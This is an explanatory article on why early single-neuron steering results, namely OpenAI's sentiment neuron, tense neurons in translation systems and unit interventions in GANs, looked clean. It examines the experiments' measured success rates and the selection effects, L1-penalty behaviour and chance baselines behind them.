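# Why early experiments in steering networks through single neurons looked clean

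## What does it mean to steer a network through one neuron?

Steering a neural network means changing the numbers it computes internally, while it runs, to change its output in a chosen way. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (April 2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever of OpenAI described a network that had learned to write Amazon product reviews one character at a time. Holding one of its 4,096 internal numbers at a high value made the reviews positive, and holding it at a low value made them mostly negative.

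Over the next two years, other groups reported similar control over the tense of a translation and the trees in a generated picture. Later studies looked less tidy. Single neurons often respond to several concepts that seem unrelated to a human observer, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). To explain why the early results looked clean, it helps to start with exactly what the experimenters changed and what they claimed.

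### Activations, neurons and interventions

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, the activation vector h = (h₁, …, hₙ), and the next layer computes its own list from that one. A neuron, or unit, is one coordinate hᵢ of such a vector. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) describes the review model's 4,096 units as "just a vector of floats", meaning decimal numbers. In a convolutional network, a design commonly used for images, the equivalent of a neuron is a channel, which is the grid of values that one filter produces as it passes over the picture.

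Some researchers use the word "neuron" more broadly than others. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2022), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, use it for any single dimension of any component's output. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) uses it only for values that come directly from a nonlinear function applied to each coordinate separately. The broader definition suits the early experiments better because they involved several quite different architectures.

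The review model was a recurrent network, which processes text one step at a time (here one byte, roughly a character) and carries a memory from each step to the next. It was a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a type that updates a memory vector, called the cell state, through multiplicative gates. The network's state summarizes the text so far, and the network uses it to compute a probability for every possible next byte. To generate a review, the program draws a byte according to those probabilities, feeds it back in as input, and repeats.

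Overwriting a neuron means replacing its value with a constant, hᵢ := c, while leaving the other coordinates alone and running the rest of the computation as usual. In a recurrent network, the experimenter has to do this at every step, because the network would otherwise recompute the value. Radford and colleagues held their neuron at −1 or +1 throughout. Ablation is the same operation used for a different purpose, in which the experimenter sets the neuron to zero or to its average value to remove its contribution and see what stops working.

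A probe is a simple classifier, often logistic regression, that learns from labelled examples to predict a concept from the activation vector. Unlike steering, it doesn't change the network. A researcher can give the probe all the neurons or only one. With one neuron, the probe amounts to a threshold, and a review counts as positive if the neuron's activation is above it and negative if below.

### A concept along one axis, and a concept between two

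Whether one neuron makes a good handle depends on geometry, and a layer with only two neurons is enough to show why. Its state is a point on a sheet of paper, with h₁ running across and h₂ running up. Suppose the rest of the network responds to two concepts, sentiment and formality, and that each corresponds to a direction, an arrow of length one starting from the origin. The amount of sentiment in the state is then the distance of the point along the sentiment arrow v, which is v₁h₁ + v₂h₂. (Real networks do not always represent concepts in this linear way. Barez and colleagues regard the idea as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.)

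Suppose the sentiment arrow lies along the horizontal axis, v = (1, 0), and the formality arrow lies along the vertical one. A negative text of neutral formality sits at (−1, 0). Setting h₁ := 1 moves the point to (1, 0), so sentiment goes from −1 to +1 and formality stays at zero. Steering is cleanest when the concept is axis-aligned, as sentiment is here.

If we tilt both arrows but keep them at right angles, sentiment can point along (0.6, 0.8) and formality along (−0.8, 0.6). The same text, negative in sentiment and neutral in formality, now sits at (−0.6, −0.8). Setting h₁ := 1 moves it to (1, −0.8), where sentiment is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.8) = −0.04 and formality is −1.28. The text has lost its negative tone without becoming positive, and as a side effect it has become much less formal. Setting h₁ to about 2.73 instead raises sentiment to +1, but formality falls to about −2.67. Adding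 twice the sentiment arrow to the original position changes both neurons and moves the text to (0.6, 0.8), where sentiment is +1 and formality is zero.

The same arithmetic holds for any number of neurons. Changing neuron i by Δ moves the concept by vᵢΔ, where vᵢ is the share of the arrow along that neuron's axis. If a concept were spread evenly over 4,096 neurons, each share would be 1/64 in size, and a single neuron would have to move 64 times as far as a perfectly aligned one for the same effect. Neurons can therefore be more or less aligned with a concept, and if one steers well at values within its normal range, that is some reason to think the concept lies close to its axis. This inference is weaker for a recurrent generator than for the drawing, because the experimenter changes the neuron at every step and each generated sentence feeds back into the next, so the effects of small changes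 can accumulate.

Steering today usually changes the whole activation vector. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes choosing a concept, computing a vector for it (for instance, the difference between the activations for "Love" and for "Hate"), and adding that vector to the activations at specific layers during generation. Overwriting one neuron's activation hᵢ with a value c is the special case in which the added vector lies along that neuron's axis, and the amount added, c − hᵢ, depends on the neuron's original activation.

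### Four claims in the phrase "a neuron for X"

Someone who calls a coordinate "the sentiment neuron" may mean any of the following, with sentiment in the place of X:

1. The neuron predicts X.
2. Changing the neuron changes X in the output.
3. No other part of the network holds X.
4. The neuron does nothing but X.

The 2017 paper shifts between all four claims. Radford and colleagues write that the unit "performs sentiment analysis" and has "a direct influence" on what the model generates. They also suggest that nearly all the sentiment information sits in "a single scalar", and that the unit "directly corresponds to sentiment". Their experiments tested prediction and influence directly. The other two claims need different evidence, because any one of the four can be true while another is false.

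A neuron's value can predict a concept perfectly without affecting the output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that takes three numbers, i, j and k, and whose hidden neurons compute i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output layer gives weight 1 to the neuron that computes the full sum and weight 0 to the other two. A probe can read i + j from the hidden layer without error, but overwriting the i + j neuron with any value leaves the output unchanged.

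Trained networks show the same gap. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed linguistic properties from the internal representations of BERT, a language model that predicts missing words, and measured how much its predictions worsened. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the predictions depended on it.

More recently, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, analyzed a probe for truthfulness in the language model Gemma-2-9B. Instead of neurons, they used dictionary features, which are directions that a second network learns from the activations. Of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's True/False answer was most sensitive. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 percent of the answers, compared with 6 percent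 for 16 features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe and 1 percent for random ones. When the team repeated the test over five resamplings with a somewhat larger set, the gap shrank to a modest but consistent difference of roughly 10 percent against 6.

An intervention can change a network's output without changing X. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. One set of heads in the model Qwen seemed to store the instruction "add these times". Removing the set damaged time arithmetic, and restoring the clean activation of its leading head repaired most of the damage. Quirke then copied the activation from an addition problem into a subtraction problem, and the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21. But copying it from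 a problem that called for the same operation as the target raised that log-probability by 1.34. The copied activation had carried over general context rather than addition, but without this control the first result would have looked like successful steering.

Changing a concept by steering neurons also does not show that the model represents the concept nowhere else. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, ranked the 768 neurons in a layer of multilingual BERT by how much their average values differed between, for example, masculine and feminine Spanish words. They then shifted the top 50 towards the opposite gender. The model got 49 percent of the words wrong, and in 37 percent of all cases it gave the right word in another gender, as intended. Setting the same 50 neurons to zero caused errors in only 1 percent of cases, none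 of them a change of gender. The model evidently did not need these neurons, even though shifting them could change a word's gender. Part of the difference comes from the size of the shift, since the highest-ranked neuron moved by eight times the gap between its averages for the two genders, probably much further than zeroing moved it. Even so, anyone who saw only the steering result would have overestimated how much the model relied on those neurons.

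Ablating a neuron can more easily refute than confirm the claim that it alone stores a concept. If the concept survives, something else must be supplying it. If the concept disappears, the neuron was necessary, but others may have been just as necessary. Barez and colleagues caution that even if a direction steers a model towards or away from refusing a request, it need not be the only place where the model represents refusal, and this applies equally to neurons.

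The claim that a neuron does nothing but X covers all inputs, including those the experimenter never tried. A neuron is monosemantic if it meets this standard and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues imagine an easily interpreted neuron that is strongly active whenever the word is "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the output towards or away from blue things when manipulated. That neuron predicts its concept, influences it and does nothing else, but the description leaves open whether other neurons also represent blue. Conversely, a concept can be represented by only one neuron, which also responds to something unrelated.

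The same survey proposes measuring specificity as the effect of an intervention on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on the target and on a set of control behaviours. If overwriting a neuron moves a sentiment score by 3 units and two control scores by half a unit each, specificity is 3/4. The result depends on which controls the experimenter includes. A neuron that looks perfectly specific on product reviews may respond to something else in legal text or code, which a test on reviews alone cannot detect.

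### Three explanations for the clean results

Radford and colleagues called it an open question why their model had recovered sentiment in such a precise and manipulable form. One answer is that the neurons really did have one meaning each. On this view, training dedicates a neuron to a concept that matters to the task, as sentiment surely does for predicting the text of a review, and the experimenters found that neuron. This is the most natural reading of the phrase "sentiment neuron", and also the most demanding, because it requires the neuron to do little besides represent sentiment.

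The result may also reflect a selection effect, a distortion that arises when people examine or report only the best cases from a search. OpenAI recounts that researchers found the now-famous neuron, one of 4,096 in the network, because a classifier with a penalty favouring few nonzero weights relied on surprisingly few units. Among so many neurons, some will track almost any concept by chance, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that probing high-dimensional activations carries a considerable risk of spurious correlations. But chance explains a neuron's influence less well than its ability to predict sentiment, since overwriting a neuron that tracked sentiment only by accident would not be expected to turn the reviews positive. Even among neurons that do influence the output, a search can pick out the most convenient one and leave the impression that the others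 work just as well.

The remaining explanation is architectural. An LSTM's gates multiply each coordinate of its memory separately, and Radford and colleagues suggested that this "may encourage axis-aligned representations". *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes the general case using the idea of a privileged basis, a set of coordinates that the architecture treats differently from a rotated set. Without such a basis, one could rotate the whole activation vector, undo the rotation in the next layer, and get a model that behaves identically but whose individual coordinates mean something else. An operation that acts on each coordinate separately breaks this symmetry and makes concepts more likely to line up with neurons, though it does not guarantee that they will.

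All three explanations can be partly true. A diagram in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) shows a layer in which some neurons carry a single feature and their neighbours carry mixtures. An architecture that favours axes could produce such a layer, a search would then tend to pick out its cleanest neurons, and a neuron found this way might well have one meaning across all product reviews. What to expect from other neurons and networks depends on how much each explanation contributes. If the search is the main reason the results looked clean, a neuron drawn at random from the same LSTM should steer the network much less well than the famous one. If the main reason is the LSTM's gates, even a thorough search of networks without them should find fewer such neurons.

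## How well did single-neuron steering work between 2017 and 2019?

Between 2017 and 2019, three experiments altered reviews, translations and pictures by changing a few neurons, and all three worked to some degree. Changing one neuron could shift the tone of a review or the tense of a verb. Even with five neurons, grammatical gender changed in only about a fifth of cases, and it took twenty to remove roughly half the trees from pictures of churches. The paper on the review experiment, the best known of the three, gave no success rate.

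### Reviews with a fixed sentiment

OpenAI trained the review model for a month on 82 million Amazon reviews, without sentiment labels. The model was a multiplicative LSTM, a variant in which the character just read determines how the network moves from one state to the next.

Radford and colleagues tested the sentiment neuron on film reviews from IMDB. A threshold on that neuron alone classified 92.30 percent of them correctly as positive or negative. A classifier using all 4,096 neurons reached 92.88 percent, only 0.58 percentage points more.

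According to OpenAI, the neuron's value changes sharply when the network reads words like "best" and "horrendous", and it also shifts at the ends of phrases and sentences. In a sentence about something that "got lost in the film", the value fell after "lost" and changed even more at the end, although the last three words carry no sentiment. The neuron seems to hold a running estimate of the tone so far, which would explain why overwriting it works. With the value held at −1, the network predicts each new character as if the preceding text had been strongly negative, and complaints become more likely than praise.

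Radford and colleagues printed random samples of the text generated at +1 and at −1. At +1, the samples praise a pair of trousers, a hammock and a replacement cord. At −1, one reviewer complains of a blank package without a barcode and calls it a waste of time and money. The samples were random, so the team cannot have picked the most convincing ones. The subject matter wanders, and one positive sample begins by admiring a weapon and ends with a recommendation for chess lovers, but the tone stays enthusiastic throughout.

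These samples are the 2017 paper's only evidence for steering. Radford and colleagues did not measure how often the intervention succeeded, and they acknowledged that the negative samples sometimes contained positive sentences. The negative samples are still the more informative ones, because Amazon reviews are mostly favourable and an untouched model would also write plenty of positive reviews. OpenAI called the neuron a "direct dial" for sentiment, but the samples show only the two extremes and no settings in between.

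Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019) provide a rough success rate in *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, a study of how easily an attacker could mass-produce fake reviews. Among other models, they tested a reimplementation of the 4,096-unit network. They took 1,000 real reviews from each of two collections, Amazon and Yelp, and used each review as opening text to generate 20 new ones. In one condition they left the network alone, and in the other they set the sentiment neuron to +1 or −1 to match the sentiment of the opening review. A separate BERT-based classifier, which was correct on about 96 percent of human-written reviews, then judged whether each new review had the same sentiment as the original.

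On Amazon, overwriting the neuron raised the share of reviews with the intended sentiment from 63.2 to 70.7 percent. On Yelp, it made no clear difference. The share went from 71.0 to 70.1 percent, a change smaller than the standard error of either figure. Nearly a third of the reviews still had the wrong sentiment, even though the opening text and the neuron's new value both matched the intended one. The classifier's mistakes probably explain few of these failures. If it erred as rarely on generated text as on human reviews, correcting for its errors would raise the Amazon figure only to about 72 percent.

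Adelani and colleagues tested a reimplementation of OpenAI's network, and its sentiment neuron may be less effective than the original's. They also found that their unmodified LSTM wrote well about food and restaurants but badly about other subjects. Given a review of a shirt, it produced an account of a restaurant visit. Even so, a gain of 7.5 points on one collection and none on the other is much less than the printed samples suggest.

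### Tense, number and gender in translation

Anthony Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, counted steering successes word by word. In each of their translation systems, an LSTM encoder processed the English sentence and produced a vector of 500 activations for each word, and an LSTM decoder used those vectors to write the translation. The team trained the systems on United Nations documents and measured steering in the English-to-Spanish system. They changed the encoder's activations only at the words whose translation they wanted to alter, then ran the decoder as usual.

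Their protocol had five steps:

1. Tag the words of the English sentences and their translations for the property of interest, such as tense, with an automatic language parser.
2. Align each English word with its counterpart in the translation, using a separate alignment program.
3. For every neuron in the encoder, fit a simple statistical model that predicts the property of the translated word from the neuron's activation at the English word. Rank the neurons by how well this works.
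4. At every word with the old value of the property, overwrite the top k neurons and translate the sentence again.
5. Tag and align the new translation. The attempt succeeds if the English word now corresponds to a word with the desired value.

For the overwritten value c, they used the formula

c = μ₁ + β(μ₁ − μ₂).

Here μ₁ is the neuron's average activation on words with the old value, such as the past tense, and μ₂ is its average on words with the new one. The experimenter chooses the number β. With the signs as printed, β has to be negative to move the activation from μ₁ towards μ₂. At β = −1 the formula gives μ₂, and at β = −2 it overshoots μ₂ by the difference between the two averages. For example, if a neuron averages −0.2 on past-tense verbs and 0.3 on present-tense verbs, β = −2 sets it to 0.8.

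Tense responded best. By overwriting the single most predictive neuron, Bau and colleagues turned past into present in 67 percent of cases and present into past in 49 percent, using the most successful of the values they tried. The counts behind these percentages are more informative than the percentages themselves:

| Original tense | Now past | Now present | Both | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
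| Past | 85 | 820 | 9 | 311 | 1,225 |
| Present | 1,586 | 256 | 30 | 1,363 | 3,235 |

In both directions, the original tense survived in only 7 or 8 percent of cases, but the new tense replaced it less often when the team pushed verbs from present to past. In that direction, 42 percent of verbs ended up aligned with no tensed word, compared with 25 percent from past to present. Anthony Bau and colleagues count these cases as partial successes because the old tense is gone. That is reasonable if the translation expresses the same meaning without tense, for instance by using a noun instead of a verb. But a damaged translation could also leave a verb without a tensed counterpart, and the counts do not separate the two possibilities. Overwriting random neurons by the same amount would help to tell them apart.

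The team checked overall quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. At the best setting for tense, the score fell by about 2 points, while setting the 50 neurons ranked least important to zero lowered it by 2 to 3 points. Some loss is unavoidable because the reference keeps the original tense, so every successful change makes the translation less like it. The drop is therefore compatible with fairly clean steering, but it cannot show that the rest of each sentence stayed the same.

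Some of the example translations show gradual control, which the review experiment did not test. For the sentence "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities", the Spanish verb went from the simple past *apoyó* to the imperfect *apoyaba* and then to the present *apoya* as the overwritten value changed. In French, *a appuyé* became *appuie*. Bau and colleagues say they picked these examples by hand.

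They had to set the neuron to +10 for Arabic, −20 for French and −50 for Chinese, and these large values are a reason for caution. A standard LSTM computes each output activation by multiplying a gate between 0 and 1 by a hyperbolic tangent between −1 and 1, so the activation always stays between −1 and 1. At −50, the neuron is at least fifty times as far from zero as it can be in normal use. As the two-neuron drawing showed, even a neuron that carries only a small part of a concept can change it if the push is large enough. The Chinese result is therefore weak evidence that tense lay close to that neuron's axis. Anthony Bau and colleagues link the large value to the fact that Chinese does not usually mark tense. The Russian example needed only −1, at the edge of the normal range.

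Number and gender were harder to control. When the five most predictive neurons were changed, the success rate reached 37 percent for number and 21 percent for gender, and changing more neurons did not help. Setting one number neuron to 0.125 changed the translation of "The interested parties" from *Las partes interesadas* to the singular *La parte interesada*, with the article and adjective changing to match the noun. Bau and colleagues credit this agreement to the decoder, which had learned to write grammatical Spanish. At 0.5, the change was too strong and the output was *Gran útil* ("great useful"), which is singular but meaningless.

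The researchers suspect that number and gender are spread over more neurons than tense is. The Spanish language may also explain the low success rate for gender. Most Spanish nouns have a fixed gender, so the system can often change it only by choosing a different word. In one example, the feminine *cuestiones* ("questions") became the masculine *temas* ("topics"). In another, *partes*, the parties to an agreement, became *partidos*, which usually means political parties or matches. Many nouns have no good synonym of the other gender, so we would expect a low success rate even if the network stored gender in a single neuron.

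### Objects in generated pictures

In *GAN Dissection*, David Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) carried out similar interventions in generative adversarial networks, or GANs. (David Bau and Anthony Bau are different researchers.) In a GAN, one network, the generator, learns to produce pictures that a second network cannot distinguish from photographs. The generator starts from a list of random numbers and builds the picture through a series of layers. They intervened mostly in its fourth layer, which has 512 units. Each unit is a channel with a separate value for each region of the picture, so an experimenter can force it on or off in one region and leave it alone elsewhere.

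The team first matched units to objects. A segmentation network labeled each pixel in the generated pictures as tree, door, sky and so on. The researchers then enlarged each unit's grid to the size of the picture and marked the region where its activation exceeded a threshold. They scored each match by intersection over union, which is the area where the region and the object overlap divided by the total area they cover together. A perfect match scores 1. One unit in a generator of living rooms scored 0.29 for sofas, and one in a generator of dining rooms scored 0.34 for tables.

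Neither unit was the only one for its object. In the fourth layer of the living-room generator, 65 of the 512 units matched sofas, and in the third layer of the dining-room generator, 31 matched tables or parts of tables. Calling any one of them "the sofa neuron" or "the table neuron" would be arbitrary. *On the Units of GANs* (David Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) reports that the same living-room layer had 86 units that matched whole objects and 149 that matched parts of objects, such as the top of a sofa.

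A match shows only that a unit is active where the object appears. To test its influence, Bau and colleagues forced a set of units U off by setting them to zero, or on by setting them to their average activation at places where the object was present. They measured the difference with the average causal effect,

δ(U) = E[s(x_on)] − E[s(x_off)].

Here x_on and x_off are the pictures with the units forced on and off, s is 1 wherever the segmentation network finds the object and 0 elsewhere, and E is the average over many random pictures and positions. The team then divided by the object's usual frequency so that rare and common objects could be compared. If trees normally cover 20 percent of the area, but cover 30 percent with the units on and 5 percent with them off, the effect is (0.30 − 0.05)/0.20 = 1.25. A set of units can therefore score well if forcing it on adds trees, if forcing it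 off removes them, or both.

Objects tended to depend on more than one unit, so the researchers had to look for good sets. There are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units out of 512, far too many to try. Instead, they gave each unit u a weight α_u between 0 and 1 that controls how strongly to intervene on it. For the "off" picture they multiplied the unit's activation r_u by 1 − α_u. For the "on" picture they replaced it with α_u k_u + (1 − α_u) r_u, where k_u is the unit's average activation where the object is present. These partial interventions vary smoothly, so gradient descent, the method that also trains the networks themselves, can adjust all 512 weights together. It looks for

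α* = argmin (−δ(α) + λ‖α‖₂),

the weights that give a large effect while staying small overall, with λ setting the balance between the two aims. The team then kept the 20 units with the largest weights. They fixed the number at 20 in order to compare objects and models on equal terms, so it does not measure how many units a door or a tree requires.

How well removal worked depended on the object and the scene. In pictures of conference rooms, switching off the 20 units for people, curtains or windows removed most of that object's pixels. Switching off the units for tables or chairs made them smaller and sparser but rarely eliminated them. Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms, but in bedrooms they were as hard to remove as conference-room chairs. In some scenes, windows only shrank or were replaced by similar-looking objects such as paintings. Bau and colleagues suggest that the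 difficulty reflects how much the training pictures varied, since nearly every conference room has chairs and nearly every bedroom has a window.

In a 2020 follow-up, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, David Bau, Zhu and colleagues switched off the 20 units that best matched trees in a generator of church pictures. Across 10,000 random pictures, this cut the number of tree pixels by 53.3 percent. Switching off 20 units could probably remove more, because the earlier paper had found a stronger effect for units chosen by the optimisation than for those chosen by their match. The side effects looked small. The buildings stayed as they were, and where a tree had stood in front of one, the generator filled in plausible walls and windows.

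Switching off one unit may not be enough to remove an object from generated pictures. In the follow-up, a threshold on one window unit in a kitchen generator predicted with 78.2 percent accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window. But the generator often produced large windows while that unit was inactive, so Bau and colleagues infer that other units could also produce them.

Adding objects depended even more on the surroundings. When the researchers forced 20 door units on at a single point in a picture of a church, a door could appear if the point was on a building, especially on an existing window. The door's size, style and orientation matched the building. The same intervention never, or almost never, produced a door on trees or in the sky. The 2020 follow-up repeated the test at every position in 10,000 pictures and found the same pattern.

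Bau and colleagues traced the change through the later layers to see where the door was lost. The change grew through the network and peaked at the twelfth layer, but it affected the last layers more near buildings than near trees or sky. The later layers therefore combine the door units' activation with information about the surroundings, so activating the units does not always produce a door.

The strongest evidence that the choice of units matters comes from removing defects rather than objects. People looked at the pictures that activated each unit most and identified 20 of the 512 units as associated with visible flaws. Bau and colleagues switched these off and compared the resulting pictures with real photographs using the Fréchet Inception Distance, a statistical measure where lower is better. The score improved from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17.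 Human judges preferred the repaired pictures to the originals in 72.4 percent of comparisons, against 49.9 percent for the pictures with random units switched off. The test used generated pictures that strongly activated the faulty units, so the average picture would presumably improve less.

### Comparing the results

The success rates cannot be compared directly. A review judged as either positive or negative has the intended sentiment about half the time by chance, and in the fake-review study the opening text alone had already raised the rate to 63.2 percent on Amazon. A competent translation system rarely changes a past-tense verb to the present by itself, so changing tense in 67 percent of cases is a much larger effect than reaching 70.7 percent for sentiment. The 53.3 percent figure for trees measures how many tree pixels were removed, and a picture that loses half of them can still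 contain a tree.

Only the sentiment and tense results come from a single neuron, and of those two, only the tense result has a large measured effect.

| System | Units changed | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon review model, 2017 | 1 of 4,096, at every step | Printed samples | Tone follows the setting; some positive sentences in negative reviews; no success rate |
| Reimplemented review model, 2019 | 1 of 4,096 | Classifier compares sentiment with that of the opening review | Amazon: 63.2% → 70.7%; Yelp: 71.0% → 70.1% |
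| English–Spanish translation, past to present | 1 of 500 | Tense of the aligned word | 67%, with a loss of about 2 BLEU points |
| English–Spanish translation, present to past | 1 of 500 | Tense of the aligned word | 49% |
| English–Spanish translation, number | 5 of 500 | Number of the aligned word | 37% |
| English–Spanish translation, gender | 5 of 500 | Gender of the aligned word | 21% |
| Church pictures, trees off | 20 of 512 | Tree pixels | 53.3% fewer |
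| Church pictures, doors on | 20 of 512 | New door pixels | Doors on buildings, almost none on trees or in the sky |
| Conference-room pictures, objects off | 20 of 512 per object | Pixels removed | Most of the people, curtains and windows; tables and chairs only reduced |
| Generated pictures, defects off | 20 of 512 | Distance from real photographs (lower is better) | 43.16 → 27.14; random units: 43.17 |

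## How were the neurons found, and how much does the search explain?

The researchers had to search for the neurons they steered with, and they mostly published the best ones. The sentiment neuron predicts sentiment too well for luck to be the explanation. The search is more of a problem if readers conclude, as they easily could, that most neurons, or most concepts, would give similar results.

### Choices made along the way

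The teams made choices at five stages: the concept and training corpus, the neuron, the value to set it to, the examples to print and the results to publish.

Radford and colleagues wanted a network that represented sentiment well, so they trained it on text similar to the reviews they would test it on. They thought it unrealistic to expect a network trained on novels to preserve the exact sentiment of a review. With all 4,096 neurons, their network beat the best published results on two collections of review sentences. It had no noticeable advantage in telling subjective sentences from objective ones, and it did poorly at judging how similar two picture captions are in meaning.

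Choosing a suitable corpus is legitimate, but it probably made a sentiment neuron more likely to form, because a reviewer's opinion affects much of what comes next in the review. So the result is weak evidence about concepts that matter less to the training text.

The encoding of tense depended on the training task in a similar way. Anthony Bau and colleagues trained three networks to translate English into each of five languages, and three more to copy English sentences. They took a tense neuron from an English–Arabic network and found the neuron in every other network that correlated with it most strongly. The best matches had correlations between 0.18 and 0.69 in absolute value in the translation networks, but only between 0.03 and 0.33 in the copying networks, presumably because a network can copy the word "held" without encoding that it is in the past tense.

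Radford's team chose a neuron by training a classifier with an L1 penalty, which favours solutions that use few neurons, and then inspecting how much each neuron contributed. Anthony Bau's team ranked the encoder's neurons with a Gaussian mixture model. For tense, such a model fits one bell curve to a neuron's activations on past-tense words and another to its activations on present-tense words, then assigns a new word to the curve that fits better. In the picture experiments, David Bau's group chose units by optimising directly for the size of their effect.

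After finding a neuron, the teams had to choose what value to set it to. Radford's team used the two ends of the range they had scaled the activations to, and the translation team reported its tense results at the value that worked best.

Some of the printed examples were also selected. The translation team picked its sentences by hand, and the well-known coloured pictures of the sentiment neuron's activation show six reviews drawn at random from 100 "high contrast" ones. The activation would presumably swing less over an average review.

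Finally, researchers choose which results to publish. Radford and colleagues report a single-neuron result for sentiment but none for subjectivity or paraphrase, although they trained classifiers for those tasks too. They do not say whether they looked for such neurons. If they looked and found none, reporting that would have helped readers judge how unusual the sentiment neuron was.

### What an L1 penalty selects

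A classifier gives each neuron i a weight wᵢ, and training adjusts the weights to minimise the error L(w) on labelled examples. An L1 penalty adds a cost proportional to the size of the weights, so that training minimises

L(w) + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

Suppose a weight wᵢ is zero. Moving it by a small amount ε adds λε to the L1 penalty and reduces the error by at most |∂L/∂wᵢ|ε. The move lowers the total only if the slope |∂L/∂wᵢ| exceeds λ, so neurons that reduce the error too little keep a weight of exactly zero. An L2 penalty uses the squares of the weights, so the same step adds only λε², which is negligible, and almost every neuron gets some weight.

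This makes L1 good at finding a short list of neurons that together predict a concept, but bad at finding all the neurons that carry it. If two neurons always have identical activations and a classifier needs a total weight of 2 on them, the L1 penalty is 2λ whether the weights are (2, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2). If the second neuron's activation is instead always 0.9 times the first's, it would need a weight of 2.22 to have the same effect, so L1 puts all the weight on the first neuron, although both carry the same information. L2 gives weight to both neurons in the identical pair, because its penalty is 2λ for an equal split and 4λ for a one-sided split.

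*H-Neurons* (2025) used an L1-penalised classifier to pick out a small set of neurons associated with hallucination, the tendency of language models to make up answers. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, using Gemma 3 4B, a language model with 348,160 neurons. They had the model answer each question ten times and kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time. The classifier selected 4 to 10 neurons, depending on the question set.

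These few neurons predicted hallucination. Given one hallucinated and one correct case, the classifier picked out the hallucinated one 81 percent of the time on trivia questions and 97 percent on biomedical ones, but only 63 percent on questions from web searches. Setting the trivia neurons to zero lowered the model's accuracy from 49.6 to 47.2 percent. Cavus and colleagues report that zeroing random neurons from the same layers did not reproduce this small effect.

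The particular choice of neurons was much less solid:

- Of 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 in size with at least one neuron that the classifier had left out.
- When the team refitted the classifier on resampled data, the selection changed. On trivia questions, the average overlap between two selections was 0.47 (the neurons in both, divided by the neurons in either). For two sets of ten, that means about six neurons in common.
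- Ranking the neurons by their weights under an L2 penalty gave a very different list. It shared 1 of 10 neurons with the L1 selection for trivia, 2 of 8 for biomedical questions and none of 4 for web searches.

Two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 share about half their variance, so the neurons left out were not exact duplicates. The sentiment neuron is a stronger case than any of these because it alone did almost as well as all 4,096 neurons together. But OpenAI's L1-penalised classifier would have used few neurons even if many others had also encoded sentiment.

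### Could a useless neuron look this good by luck?

Suppose that none of the 4,096 neurons had anything to do with sentiment, and that we scored each one on 2,000 reviews, half of them positive. A useless neuron gets each review right with probability 1/2. Its score is therefore 50 percent on average, with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 2,000) ≈ 0.011,

or 1.1 percentage points. If the neurons are independent of each other, the luckiest of 4,096 will typically land about 3.6 standard errors above the average. That puts it at 50 + 3.6 × 1.1, or about 54 percent.

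If we also choose the best threshold for each neuron after seeing the labels, and let a high activation count as either positive or negative, the top-scoring neuron reaches about 55 percent by luck. Neurons in a real network are usually correlated, which means fewer independent attempts, so the top score from luck tends to be lower.

Picking the luckiest of 4,096 useless neurons does not plausibly explain the sentiment neuron's 92.30 percent accuracy. On 2,000 reviews, that accuracy would be almost 38 standard errors above chance, and the probability that any of the 4,096 would reach it by luck is less than one in 10³⁰⁰.

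Luck matters much more when labels are scarce. A useless neuron has a 1 in 2,048 (1/2¹¹) chance of sorting 11 examples correctly, so about two of 4,096 useless neurons would get all 11 right. According to OpenAI, its L1-penalised classifier needed just 11 labelled sentences to match an earlier network trained on 6,920. A perfect score on those 11 would mean nothing by itself, but the result is impressive because the classifier also did well on sentences it had not seen.

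Researchers can also fool themselves by counting every neuron that passes a conventional significance test, since about 205 of 4,096 useless neurons would pass at the usual 5 percent level. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a demonstration of this problem, in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "brain activity" that predicted the people's emotions. They had tested many locations in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. The usual correction divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. For our 4,096 neurons and 2,000 reviews, a neuron would then have to score about 55 percent to pass, which the sentiment neuron does easily.

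*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also proposes a harder test, which is to compare the neuron with the best neuron in an untrained network of the same design. Even in a network with random weights, the activations depend on the words in the input, so some of them will carry a little information about sentiment. In an untrained BERT that processed 300 sentences from film reviews, a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance. A neuron can therefore do better than chance without the network having learned anything, which makes the untrained network a fairer comparison.

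Radford and colleagues do not report a comparison with untrained neurons, but an untrained neuron would be very unlikely to match their sentiment neuron. They list a strong supervised classifier that learned from labelled reviews which words and short phrases signal praise or complaint. Its accuracy was 91.87 percent, slightly below the sentiment neuron's. To match the sentiment neuron, an untrained neuron would have to do slightly better than this classifier with weights that had never been adjusted.

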